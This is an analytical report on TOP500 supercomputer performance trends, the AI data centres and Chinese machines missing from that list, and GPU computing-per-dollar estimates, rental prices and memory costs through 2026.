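Growth in the performance of the fastest machines sped up after 2018, which Benhari and colleagues link to the arrival of accelerators, while growth across the list as a whole kept slowing. From 2014 to 2022, the list's combined performance grew 41% a year, or doubled every two years. This agrees with *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025), which found that growth since the break fits Moore's law. Strohmaier and colleagues used a faster version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, or 1.59 times a year. The growth they found after 2008, 1.55 times a year,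 was slightly below that rate but well above the two-year doubling used by Benhari and colleagues.

Nobody has established why growth slowed. Konyukhov and Moskovsky (2025), in *Recent Technology Trends in High-Performance Computing*, attribute it to slower progress in chips and limited budgets. According to Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, Strohmaier said at a conference in November 2025 that growth had "tremendously slowed down" and that the TOP500 organisers had no proof of the reason.

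### From Fugaku to LineShine

The four most recent leaders are all still on the list. Their latest scores, with the power they draw while running HPL, are:

| Machine | Score, petaFLOP/s | Peak, petaFLOP/s | Score as share of peak | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 442 | 537 | 82% | 29.9 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% | 24.6 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% | 29.7 |
| LineShine | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% | 42.2 |

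Frontier replaced Fugaku as the fastest machine in June 2022 with two and a half times its score, and has always drawn less power than Fugaku. Fugaku uses only CPUs, while Frontier gets most of its speed from GPUs. Frontier's score has since risen 23%, from 1.102 to 1.353 exaFLOP/s, with only about 4% more processor cores. El Capitan took the lead in November 2024 and improved from 1.742 to 1.809 exaFLOP/s by the following November, according to TOP500 (2025).

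LineShine is an exception to this pattern. A team led from Sun Yat-sen University in China built it without GPUs, and it draws 42% more power than El Capitan.

The growth of No. 1 since 2022 depends heavily on the starting month. From Frontier's first score in June 2022 to LineShine's in June 2026, the leader's speed grew by a factor of 1.99, or 19% a year, the slowest four-year growth in the table above. Starting one list earlier, in November 2021, makes Fugaku the base and raises the factor to 4.97, or about 42% a year, because the period then includes Frontier's jump. Forecasters would get a better rate by fitting a line through many leaders, or at least by starting and finishing just after a new machine has taken over. The 38% a year since June 2013 is measured between two such points 13 years apart, and is a better guide than either shorter figure.

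Strohmaier said in 2024 not to expect a ten-exaFLOP/s system by 2030, and recent growth rates are consistent with that. Starting from LineShine's score, the record would reach 4.4 exaFLOP/s in June 2030 at 19% a year, or about 7.9 at 38%.

### What the record measures besides technology

A frontier series based on HPL measures how well machines run HPL, which for a long time was a good proxy for how well they ran other programs. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the November leaders with the winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for outstanding scientific computations, from 1993 to 2014. The leaders' speed grew by a factor of 1.89 a year and the prize-winners' by 1.85. The two series had a correlation of 0.99, but this is weak evidence because any two steadily growing series correlate strongly. Stronger evidence is that the winning programs ran at about half the leader's HPL speed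 on average, and this ratio changed little over two decades.

Growth rates on different benchmarks have since diverged. Benhari and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2022 the best HPL score grew 7.7-fold and the best HPCG score 5.5-fold. The best score on Graph500, which tests how fast a machine can follow the links in a large network, grew only 3.3-fold. HPCG and Graph500 both depend more on moving data than HPL does.

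Government budgets shape the record as much as the benchmark does. All 22 leaders served government laboratories, universities or public research centres in three countries. ASCI Red, the first machine to reach one teraFLOP/s, was almost three times as fast as the leader seven months earlier. No sudden advance in chips explains that jump. The money for ASCI Red came from a US defence programme, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which TOP500 describes as a completely new source of funds.

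Public projects are also slow. Planning for Japan's CP-PACS began in the summer of 1991 and the education ministry approved the project the following spring, but the machine did not reach No. 1 until November 1996. A change in funding or technology can therefore take about five years to show up in the series. Benhari and colleagues estimate that owners usually keep a machine for five to seven years. Machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached No. 1 in 2000, 2004, 2012 and 2024. Few institutions can buy a leading machine, so the series can stay flat simply because none of them is due for a new one.

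Site power is the other large influence. Konyukhov and Moskovsky studied the machines with more than a quarter of the leader's speed, usually two to five on each list. Between June 2013 and June 2024, these machines' median score grew 33-fold and their median power rose from 8.2 to 26.3 megawatts, so part of the gain in speed came from using more electricity. The leaders from Fugaku to El Capitan all used at most about 30 megawatts, so a new leader in those years had to get more speed from a similar supply.

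LineShine ranks first because its operators went well past that level. At its measured efficiency, a smaller LineShine limited to El Capitan's 29.7 megawatts would score about 1.55 exaFLOP/s and rank second, behind El Capitan.

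## What the TOP500 list no longer records

LineShine is the fastest computer whose owner has submitted a score to the TOP500. A faster one may be missing from the list. Nobody knows exactly what share of the world's large computers the list includes, because nobody has a complete count of them.

Missing machines are hard to notice because the list always has 500 entries. If the owner of a machine that would rank 50th doesn't submit it, every machine below it moves up one place and a slower one takes the last slot. The list therefore understates the performance of the world's 500 fastest computers. If 100 unlisted computers were faster than the machine at No. 400, that machine would really be the world's 500th fastest.

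Some owners choose not to submit their machines to the TOP500. Other machines use chips that are weak at FP64 arithmetic, so an HPL score would measure little of what they can do. Much of the hardware that might have gone into new scientific computers also now goes to companies building AI data centres, so the list's growth is a poor guide to the growth of computing.

### China and other owners who stay away

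China had 47 systems on the list in June 2025, second to the United States with 175, according to Wikipedia. Balci counts 40, apparently for the November 2025 edition. By November 2026 China had 18 and ranked seventh, while the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

A computer drops off the list once enough faster ones have joined, so the loss of 29 Chinese machines in 17 months doesn't mean that China switched them off. Chinese owners have submitted almost nothing to replace them. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) mentions only one Chinese newcomer in November 2026, a cloud system from the state-owned company China Telecom with Chinese processors and accelerators.

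Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting systems to the list. TechSpot (2026) dates the change to 2023, when worsening relations with the United States led Beijing to withhold its most capable systems. The Express Tribune (2026) similarly calls LineShine China's first listing in three years. Balci writes that China has submitted no new supercomputer since 2016, which is probably too early, since ServerNews reports that chips from the Chinese maker Hygon were still entering the list in November 2018.

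Chinese centres kept building supercomputers during those years. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China is known to have several exascale-class systems, which reach about one exaFLOP/s. It calls Germany's JUPITER the first "certified" exascale machine outside the United States, which allows for uncertified ones in China. The best known Chinese system is Sunway OceanLight. Pilz and colleagues found few details about it and were unsure whether its processors counted as AI chips, but included it in their dataset as the first machine with more than 100,000 AI chips.

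LineShine ended the absence of new large Chinese machines from the list in June 2026, but no others had followed by November, according to TOP500 (2026). *TOP500*, in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, cites media reports that LineShine had no state funding, so its developers could submit it without the extra approvals that other Chinese machines, some perhaps faster, would need. This would explain why only LineShine appeared, but it is hard to verify, and the machine's location in a national supercomputing centre casts some doubt on it.

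According to Wikipedia, China's share of the list's total performance was 2% in June 2025. LineShine alone supplied 11% of the total in November 2026. This increase came from one owner's decision to publish a score, rather than from China's computing power growing that fast relative to everyone else's. Without LineShine, El Capitan would still have led in June 2026, and the leader's speed would have grown 13% a year since Frontier's first score in 2022, instead of 19%.

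Some owners outside China also keep their machines off the list. The Next Platform (2025) describes both the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois and the Chinese national laboratories as boycotting it. It adds that absent owners may still run HPL to check a new machine. In those cases the owner has a score but keeps it private, so the benchmark itself isn't what prevents a submission.

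### Company machines and FP64

Three of the ten fastest listed machines belong to companies. The Italian energy company Eni owns two, HPC7 and HPC6. The third is Eagle, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. It ranks seventh, with 561.2 petaFLOP/s from Nvidia H100 chips, and is the only machine in the top ten from one of the large companies that build AI data centres.

Companies are more common further down the list, where Balci finds systems from Nvidia, SoftBank, the cloud provider Nebius and the translation company DeepL. The largest AI machines are missing. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* pointed out that the June 2025 list had no results for the computers used by xAI and OpenAI, three months after xAI's Colossus had reached 200,000 chips.

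Those companies would gain little from an HPL score. Their programs run in FP16 or shorter formats, and an HPL score reflects only a small part of what the owner of a machine like SoftBank's CHIE-4 bought. Running HPL at full scale also takes a machine away from paying work. The companies may plausibly also want secrecy from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more.

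### The AI supercomputer dataset

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset because they considered the TOP500, which depends on voluntary submissions, too incomplete to show trends in AI computing. Their dataset includes machines that contain AI chips and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when they begin operating. As the leading machines improved, this threshold rose more than 50-fold from early 2019, to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in FP16 in March 2025.

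The dataset draws on web searches, company announcements, existing lists and records of notable AI models. Its compilers looked up the chips, opening date, owner and location of each candidate. The dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. The TOP500 was among its main sources, so it is not fully independent of that list.

The dataset also has large gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimated its coverage at 10–20% by comparing it with figures for chip production and sales. It includes about 10% of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024, about 15% of the chips held by the largest companies, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Coverage also varies by company, with roughly half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Adding one large system could noticeably change the totals.

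Companies owned less than 40% of the FP16 performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and mixed ownership accounts for the rest. This shift is too large to be explained by gaps in the dataset's coverage. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift was probably larger.

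The largest machines also moved from public to company ownership. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputers were Summit and Sierra, which the US Department of Energy had built for science. By March 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public machine and first on the TOP500, had 22% of the AI computing power (FP16 performance) of Colossus, a company machine that didn't appear on the list. Between 2019 and 2025 the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold. If both rates continued, the ratio between them would double about every two years.

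### The November 2026 list

In November 2026, 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest in its history, possibly because hardware is going to other buyers. A year earlier there were 45, which The Next Platform already thought was far below the number of large machines installed. Before 2012, each list had about 190 new machines.

Growth was also weak, though not everywhere. The table uses the speeds that Tom's Hardware reported for both editions.

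| Position on the list | June 2026, petaFLOP/s | November 2026, petaFLOP/s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 2,198 | 2,198 | none |
| No. 50 | 49.85 | 55.81 | +12.0% |
| No. 100 | 21.85 | 22.74 | +4.1% |
| No. 500 | 2.662 | 2.857 | +7.3% |
| Sum of all 500 | 18,740 | 19,570 | +4.4% |

None of the top ten systems had a new score, so the whole increase in the sum came from systems ranked below them. South Korea's HANGANG entered at No. 12 with 342.6 petaFLOP/s. Its score and that of Lux, another newcomer, together equal about two-thirds of the net increase.

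At 27 newcomers per edition, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. Owners usually keep a machine for five to seven years, so either the number of newcomers will recover or the list will fill with machines older than that.

The list's organisers attribute the shortage of newcomers to the AI boom rather than slower technology, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). They say memory and other components are hard to get because the biggest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, dominate the market, and they cite an estimate that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They also describe a move from capability systems, built to run one enormous calculation, to capacity systems, built to run many jobs at once.

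These figures show that companies hold most AI hardware, but they don't show that any particular laboratory lost an order to them. Ordinary buying cycles could also explain part of the drop, since some public laboratories are between purchases. Oak Ridge's next machine, Discovery, is due in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA. The TOP500 organisers expect the top of the list to change when the next generation of large systems is ready.

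HANGANG, the fastest newcomer, uses Nvidia's GH200, the same chip as JUPITER and Switzerland's Alps, which were already on the list. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a public project might also use an existing chip if it made the choice years before it opened.

Epoch AI's count of AI data centres shows how much computing is missing from the TOP500 list. ITPro reported that the 96 sites Epoch tracked in November held 15.8 million H100-equivalents. The two largest, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, held 2.12 million between them. The average across all 96 was about 165,000, not far below all of Colossus in March 2025. By comparison, El Capitan's FP16 performance equals that of roughly 44,000 H100s.

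### Why no single conversion to FP64 works

One might hope to put these sites on the TOP500's scale by converting H100-equivalents into FP64 exaFLOP/s. Different machines give very different conversion factors.

Suppose a forecaster wants the FP64 peak of Colossus, whose FP16 peak was 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 200 exaFLOP/s. Two listed machines suggest a factor:

- El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's FP16 performance, or 44 exaFLOP/s, and an FP64 peak of 2.82 exaFLOP/s. Its ratio is about 16, which gives Colossus an FP64 peak of 12.8 exaFLOP/s.
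- Tom's Hardware gives Lux a peak of 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8, or about 10 in FP16 if doubling the bits halves the speed, and 0.317 in FP64. Its ratio is about 32, which gives Colossus 6.3 exaFLOP/s.

Either answer would put Colossus far above El Capitan's peak, but one is twice the other. Measured speeds vary even more. In the June 2026 TOP500 results, mixed precision sped up CHIE-4 almost seven times as much as LineShine, so using one machine's speedup to estimate the other's would be wrong by that same factor.

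Using a fixed factor to convert H100-equivalents to FP64 speed can also get the direction of change wrong. If a company replaced its H100s with the same number of B300s, its FP64 speed would fall, but the converted figure would rise because its H100-equivalents had increased.

Even FP16 performance and H100-equivalents don't convert at a fixed rate. Pilz and colleagues calculate H100-equivalents by taking a chip's speed in the shortest number format it supports, down to 8 bits, and dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed. The American machines in their dataset have 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in FP16 and 850,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent. The Chinese machines have 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 110,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, probably because more of the Chinese capacity is in chips that gain little from moving to 8-bit numbers.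 The American total is therefore almost five times the Chinese total in FP16 performance, but almost eight times in H100-equivalents.

A rough upper limit on the list's share of AI computing is still possible. If every listed machine ran 24.4 times as fast with mixed precision, as CHIE-4 does, the whole list would reach 478 exaFLOP/s. An H100 has an FP16 peak of about one petaFLOP/s, so Epoch AI's 96 sites have a combined peak of about 15,800 exaFLOP/s. The list would equal 3% of that. Comparing measured speeds with peak ones understates the list's share, but doubling the list's total would raise its share only to 6%, and most listed machines speed up much less than CHIE-4.

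### Slower technology or a changed sample

Growth on the TOP500 has slowed partly because computers are improving more slowly and partly because the list has become less representative of them. Growth slowed at the bottom of the list in 2008 and at the top around 2013. Chinese owners stopped submitting their best machines years later, and AI spending also surged after the slowdown. Machines missing from the list therefore can't explain the original slowdown, but they can explain why the list has missed the growth since.

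Pilz and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change matters. From Summit's first No. 1 score in June 2018 to El Capitan's in November 2024, the TOP500 leader's FP64 speed grew 1.5-fold a year. Over nearly the same period, the FP16 speed of the leading public AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year. Both groups have the same kind of owner and share some machines, so most of this difference probably comes from the number format. The FP16 speed of company machines grew faster still, at 2.7-fold a year, because of who was buying and how much they spent.

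On a logarithmic scale, the format accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between 1.5 and 2.7, and the owners for about three-fifths. These shares are rough because the TOP500 rate is based on two measured scores, while the other rates come from lines fitted to peak speeds, and the rate for public machines has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 2.2.

The part of the list's slowdown due to number format reflects a real slowdown in FP64 arithmetic, which chip designers have given up in favor of AI performance. The part due to ownership reflects growth in the leading AI supercomputers that the list mostly missed, rather than a slowdown in technology. Performance per chip and the number of chips in those machines each grew 1.6-fold a year, so better chips and bigger budgets contributed about equally to their growth.

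The TOP500 is a poor basis for forecasting AI computing because it measures performance in FP64, a number format that AI rarely uses, and follows public budgets, while companies do most of the spending on AI computing. Neither problem would affect a forecast of FP64 computing for public science.

### What the list still measures, and what could replace it

The TOP500 remains a good record of public scientific computing outside China. Most American, European and Japanese research centres submit their large machines, and HPL measures a kind of arithmetic that many of their programs use. Each score comes from an actual run, whereas most figures for AI data centres come from specification sheets. The list also shows which hardware scientists buy. Between June and November 2026 the number of machines with accelerators rose from 275 to 291, and AMD chips powered 202 systems, up from 177 a year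 earlier.

The three main ways to estimate the computing that the list misses all give incomplete records of the largest machines.

Chip sales give the widest coverage because they include chips wherever they are installed, whether or not the owner discloses them. Epoch AI estimates from sales that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Sales data don't show how many chips work together in one place, so they can't identify the fastest machine. They also include chips still waiting for a building or a power connection. Chips that are never sold are harder to count. Pilz and colleagues note that Google keeps its own AI chips, called TPUs, for internal use and publishes little about where they are.

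Satellite images and building permits can identify individual sites, including those their owners don't disclose. They show buildings and power equipment but not chips, so analysts have to estimate how much computing each megawatt supports, which varies widely. An analyst who knew only New Carlisle's power capacity and assumed it had the same computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 would overestimate New Carlisle's computing by almost half. Even Epoch AI's two figures for Colossus 2 differ by about a third. Images also can't show whether a campus runs as a single computer or as many separate ones.

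Company announcements often give the type and number of chips, which images can't show, but companies choose what to announce. A dataset that relies heavily on announcements, like that of Pilz and colleagues, therefore misses most of the total.

Comparing these sources can reveal errors in each. Tom's Hardware reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's installed AI computing exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents, while ITPro gives 15.8 million for the 96 tracked sites alone. Those sites can hardly hold nearly all the world's AI chips, so the world total probably dates from the end of 2025, like the ownership estimate that Tom's Hardware quotes beside it. If installed computing then grew as fast as quarterly sales, the world had about 35 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, and the tracked sites held a little under half.

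## Computing per dollar

The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more computing. Price-performance measures only how much computing a dollar buys. Published estimates of its growth for GPUs range from 17% a year, which doubles it every 4.4 years, to 59% a year, which doubles it every 1.5 years. Much of the difference comes from the researchers' choice of prices and chips.

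### Which price, for which hardware

Researchers use four kinds of price. The launch price is what the seller asks when a chip first appears, and the transaction price is what customers pay. For companies that design their own chips, the procurement cost is what they pay a partner to supply the chips. The rental price is what a cloud provider charges for an hour's use.

Even the price buyers pay for an H100 is uncertain. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues regard the launch price as more theoretical than official. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold four million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. In the methodology for its chip sales data, Epoch AI derives an average closer to $30,000 from Nvidia's revenue reports. It also cites a 2024 report of $20,000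 to $23,000 per chip, and public listings of complete servers that work out to about $35,000 per chip.

An H100's peak speed is about 990 teraFLOP/s in FP16, so a dollar buys 50 billion FLOP/s if the chip costs $20,000 and 28 billion if it costs $35,000. The difference equals about 17 months of progress at 49% a year, the growth rate that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025.

Some of that difference is the cost of the rest of the server. One estimate puts the price of a server with eight H100s at 38% more than the eight chips alone. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly ships in racks that join 72 GPUs to 36 CPUs. A GB200 rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while Huang put the price of the standalone chip, the B200, at $30,000 to $40,000. Buildings, cooling and power connections cost extra. These additions affect growth rates only if their share of the total cost changes, as it can when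 a manufacturer starts selling racks instead of separate chips.

Researchers also have to decide whether to adjust for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't, which makes their growth rates a few percentage points lower than they would be in constant dollars. Our World in Data adjusts with the US Consumer Price Index, because nobody publishes a comprehensive index of AI prices. The consumer index reflects what else the money could have bought. Dividing by an index of AI chip prices would cancel the gains that the series tracks.

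The trend also depends on which chips are counted and how they are weighted. A researcher can fit it to every chip released, to the best chip at each date, or to an average weighted by what customers spent. If every chip counts equally, one that hardly anyone bought affects the trend as much as the H100.

### Estimates from launch prices

The longest records come from general-purpose processors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2001 that the number of instructions per second a dollar buys doubled every 1.6 years. AI Impacts, a research group, later found that CPU price-performance had doubled every 2.3 years since 1940. The two estimates may differ because they use different units of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found a doubling time of 1.7 years when they counted instructions and 2.3 years when they counted FLOP.

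These figures appear in a 2022 study of GPUs by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI. They merged two earlier datasets, removed duplicates, and dropped all chips from before 2006, whose speeds they could not check. This left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, including many made for video games. The table compares their results with the more recent ones and includes confidence intervals for doubling times where the researchers give them.

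| Chips | Operations counted | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | Epoch AI, 2022 |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 | 40% | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | Epoch AI, 2022 |
| Best value in each month, 57 GPUs | FP32 | 26% | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | Epoch AI, 2022 |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 | 40.8% | 2.0 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
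| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32 | 31.3% | 2.5 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | Epoch AI, 2026 |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered 2.5 years the most reliable figure. The machine-learning GPUs seem to have improved faster, but the confidence intervals overlap. AI laboratories may also have moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew, which would make the trend steeper even if hardware improved at the same pace. The best-value chips improved more slowly than the whole group, and those two intervals barely overlap.

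A trend fitted to the best chips also has few data points. An earlier estimate by Bergal (2019) used nine, and gave doubling times of 4.4 years for FP32 and 1.8 years for one kind of FP16 operation. The shortest estimated doubling time, 1.5 years, came from the Median Group in 2018, which has since corrected problems in its data.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only about two-thirds of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and excluded the rest from this part of the analysis. Those prices rose 14.8% a year, while FP16 speed rose 62.3%. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 41% a year (1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41), close to the 40.8% in the table. The speed of Nvidia's top GPU of each year rose faster, at 68.7% a year, but its price rose 22.7% a year, so its speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly than the whole range's.

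The studies mostly agree on FP32. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis found that computing per dollar grew 30% a year in both FP16 and FP32, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 31% in FP32. The studies differ on FP16, mainly because Del Sozzo and colleagues count Tensor Cores and ordinary cores as one series.

Baily and colleagues (2025) studied a broad mix of gaming and data-centre GPUs and reported that the price of a teraFLOP/s fell about 24% a year, so computing per dollar rose about 32% a year (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32). But their separate averages, with speed rising 23% a year and prices falling 1%, imply a rise of only 24%. Their result therefore lies between 24% and 32%, at or a little below the other FP32 estimates.

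Memory has improved much less per dollar than arithmetic. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, memory capacity per dollar grew 9.0% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8%.

### Chips that customers bought

Launch prices describe what was on offer. Epoch AI's 2026 series instead estimates what customers bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For every quarter it calculates

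performance per dollar = Σ (score × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sum runs over 24 kinds of chip and the score is peak bit-operations per second. The result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on each.

In the last quarter of 2024, for example, customers spent $19.6 billion on H100s and H200s and $7.7 billion on GB200s. On Epoch AI's scale, where the computing per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price is 1, the H100s and H200s were at 0.90 in that quarter and the GB200s were at 1.72. The average for these two groups, weighted by spending, is (19.6 × 0.90 + 7.7 × 1.72) / 27.3, or 1.13. The table applies the same calculation to all the chips in Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

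| Quarter | Total spending, billion 2025 dollars | Share spent on H100 and H200 | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | 63% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 71% | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
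| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 21% | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 7% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Computing per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024. Customers switched from A100s to H100s, which gave about 27% more performance per dollar, and then kept buying H100s. The H100's performance per dollar rose from 0.80 to 0.90 during that time because Nvidia's price fell slightly and inflation made each dollar worth less.

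Average computing per dollar dipped in 2023. Spending on H100s and H200s almost tripled between the first and second quarters, while Google's TPUs and other chips that provided more computing per dollar made up a smaller share of a much larger total.

Average performance per dollar roughly doubled in the year from late 2024 because customers moved their spending from a chip at about 0.9 to one at 1.7 and then to one at 2.3. No single chip doubled its performance per dollar in that time. Once a new generation has taken most of the spending, customers have little left to move, and the average stalls until a newer generation arrives in volume. Another stall may have begun, since the average rose only 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025.

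A steady growth rate describes such a series only roughly. Epoch AI fits a line to the 12 quarters and gets 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, and delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is also 49% a year over nine years, which is some reason to think the short series is not far from the longer trend.

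Part of the 2025 jump depends on FP4 scores. The standalone B300 scores about 1.6 times as high in FP4 as in FP8, and Epoch AI's figure for the GB300 matches an FP4 score. Most other chips score about the same in both formats. In FP8, the GB300 would score about 1.5 in the table's units, below the GB200's 1.76, because it costs more and performs hardly any better. Recalculating the series using FP8 lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year, and the average stops rising in the third quarter of 2025.

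Export rules also affect the series. Nvidia designed a weakened chip, the H20, for sale in China, with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for more than a tenth of all spending in early 2025, and without it that quarter's average would have been 9% higher.

Epoch AI's estimates also use a single price for each chip except the H100 and H200, so they don't reflect later price changes. They omit some makers, including Intel and Cerebras.

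### The seller's margin

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e offered the most computing per dollar of any chip sold in late 2025, at 5.88 against 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300. Google designs the TPU but does not sell it, and buys it through Broadcom, another chip company, at the cost of production plus Broadcom's margin. The GB300's price includes Nvidia's considerably larger margin.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies that Nvidia's margin on the chip is about 80%, so buyers pay about five times what it costs to make. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor costs $2,900, and the packaging that joins the parts costs $1,100. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounts for less than 15% of the production cost.

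If the GB300 carries the same 80% margin, Nvidia could match the TPU v6e's figure by cutting the price 60% and still keep a 50% margin. The GB300's measured price-performance would rise 2.5-fold without any change to the chip. Nvidia's actual margin is probably lower than 80% because, as Epoch AI points out, it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger assemblies that likely have lower margins.

TPUs also affect the market's average computing per dollar. In the third quarter of 2025, the v6e accounted for 6% of spending and 15% of the computing power sold. The average would rise if Google bought more TPUs and others bought fewer Nvidia chips, even without better chip designs.

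Forecasters should not treat all growth in price-performance as technical progress. Competition could lower Nvidia's margin and raise the growth rate for a few years, but the extra growth would end once the margin could fall no further. Eliminating an 80% margin would produce a one-time fivefold increase in computing per dollar.

Outside customers don't get TPUs at Google's cost. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives a rent of $2.70 an hour for a v6e, including any markup by Google. Google claims, based on its own benchmarks, that the chip has about four times the price-performance of a rented H100 on language models. For a customer choosing between the two, rents and measured speeds are more useful than Epoch AI's ratio of 5.88.

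### What a purchase price leaves out

The number of operations a dollar of purchase price buys depends on how long the chip works, and Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's chips at three to six years. A chip that lasts six years does twice as many operations per dollar of purchase price as one that lasts three, the same gain as 21 months of growth at 49% a year.

Investors disagree about which end of that range is right. The short-seller Michael Burry claimed in 2025 that big technology companies write off their AI chips over too long a period, which inflates their profits (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). If he is right, estimates of FLOP per dollar that assume a long chip life are too high.

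The price also leaves out electricity, cooling, buildings, staff and the cost of borrowing. Rents include all of these, along with the hours when nobody uses the chip and the provider's profit. A $26,000 H100 that runs continuously for four years costs about $0.74 an hour. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market, puts the lowest recent rent on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour, in October 2025. That is more than twice the hourly cost of the chip itself.

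Peak speed per dollar can also rank chips differently from the work they do per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running a large language model on B200s and on racks of GB300s, per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When each user receives 63 tokens a second, the GB300 is cheaper, at $0.06 against $0.13. At 103 tokens a second, the B200 is cheaper, at $0.30 against $0.38, even though it looks worse on a specification sheet.

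### Rents and memory prices in 2026

SemiAnalysis found that the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar of rent bought 28% less computing on the same chip. Until late 2025 most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. But demand jumped, largely from AI agents that write software, and providers sold all their on-demand capacity. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

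Rents kept rising through the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H200 rents had risen 160% since January, B200 rents 120% and H100 rents 35%, based on data from Ornn, a platform for trading AI computing (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than in January. Rents for all the chips studied were 9% to 143% higher than if the chips had lost value evenly over six years.

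Estimates of the increase vary by source because providers negotiate most contracts in private. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, warns that advertised prices often lag contract prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices also change quickly. Ornn's H100 figure rose 22% in the month to early September, from $2.69 to $3.28.

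Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups advertised rents by the age of the chip. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the newest group's median rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Part of that rise may come from more expensive models joining the newest group.

Memory prices rose even faster than rents. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 were on course to reach about five times their year-earlier level for DDR5, the main memory in most servers, and about four times for LPDDR5, a low-power type. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen. Some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, so fewer GPUs reached the rental market.

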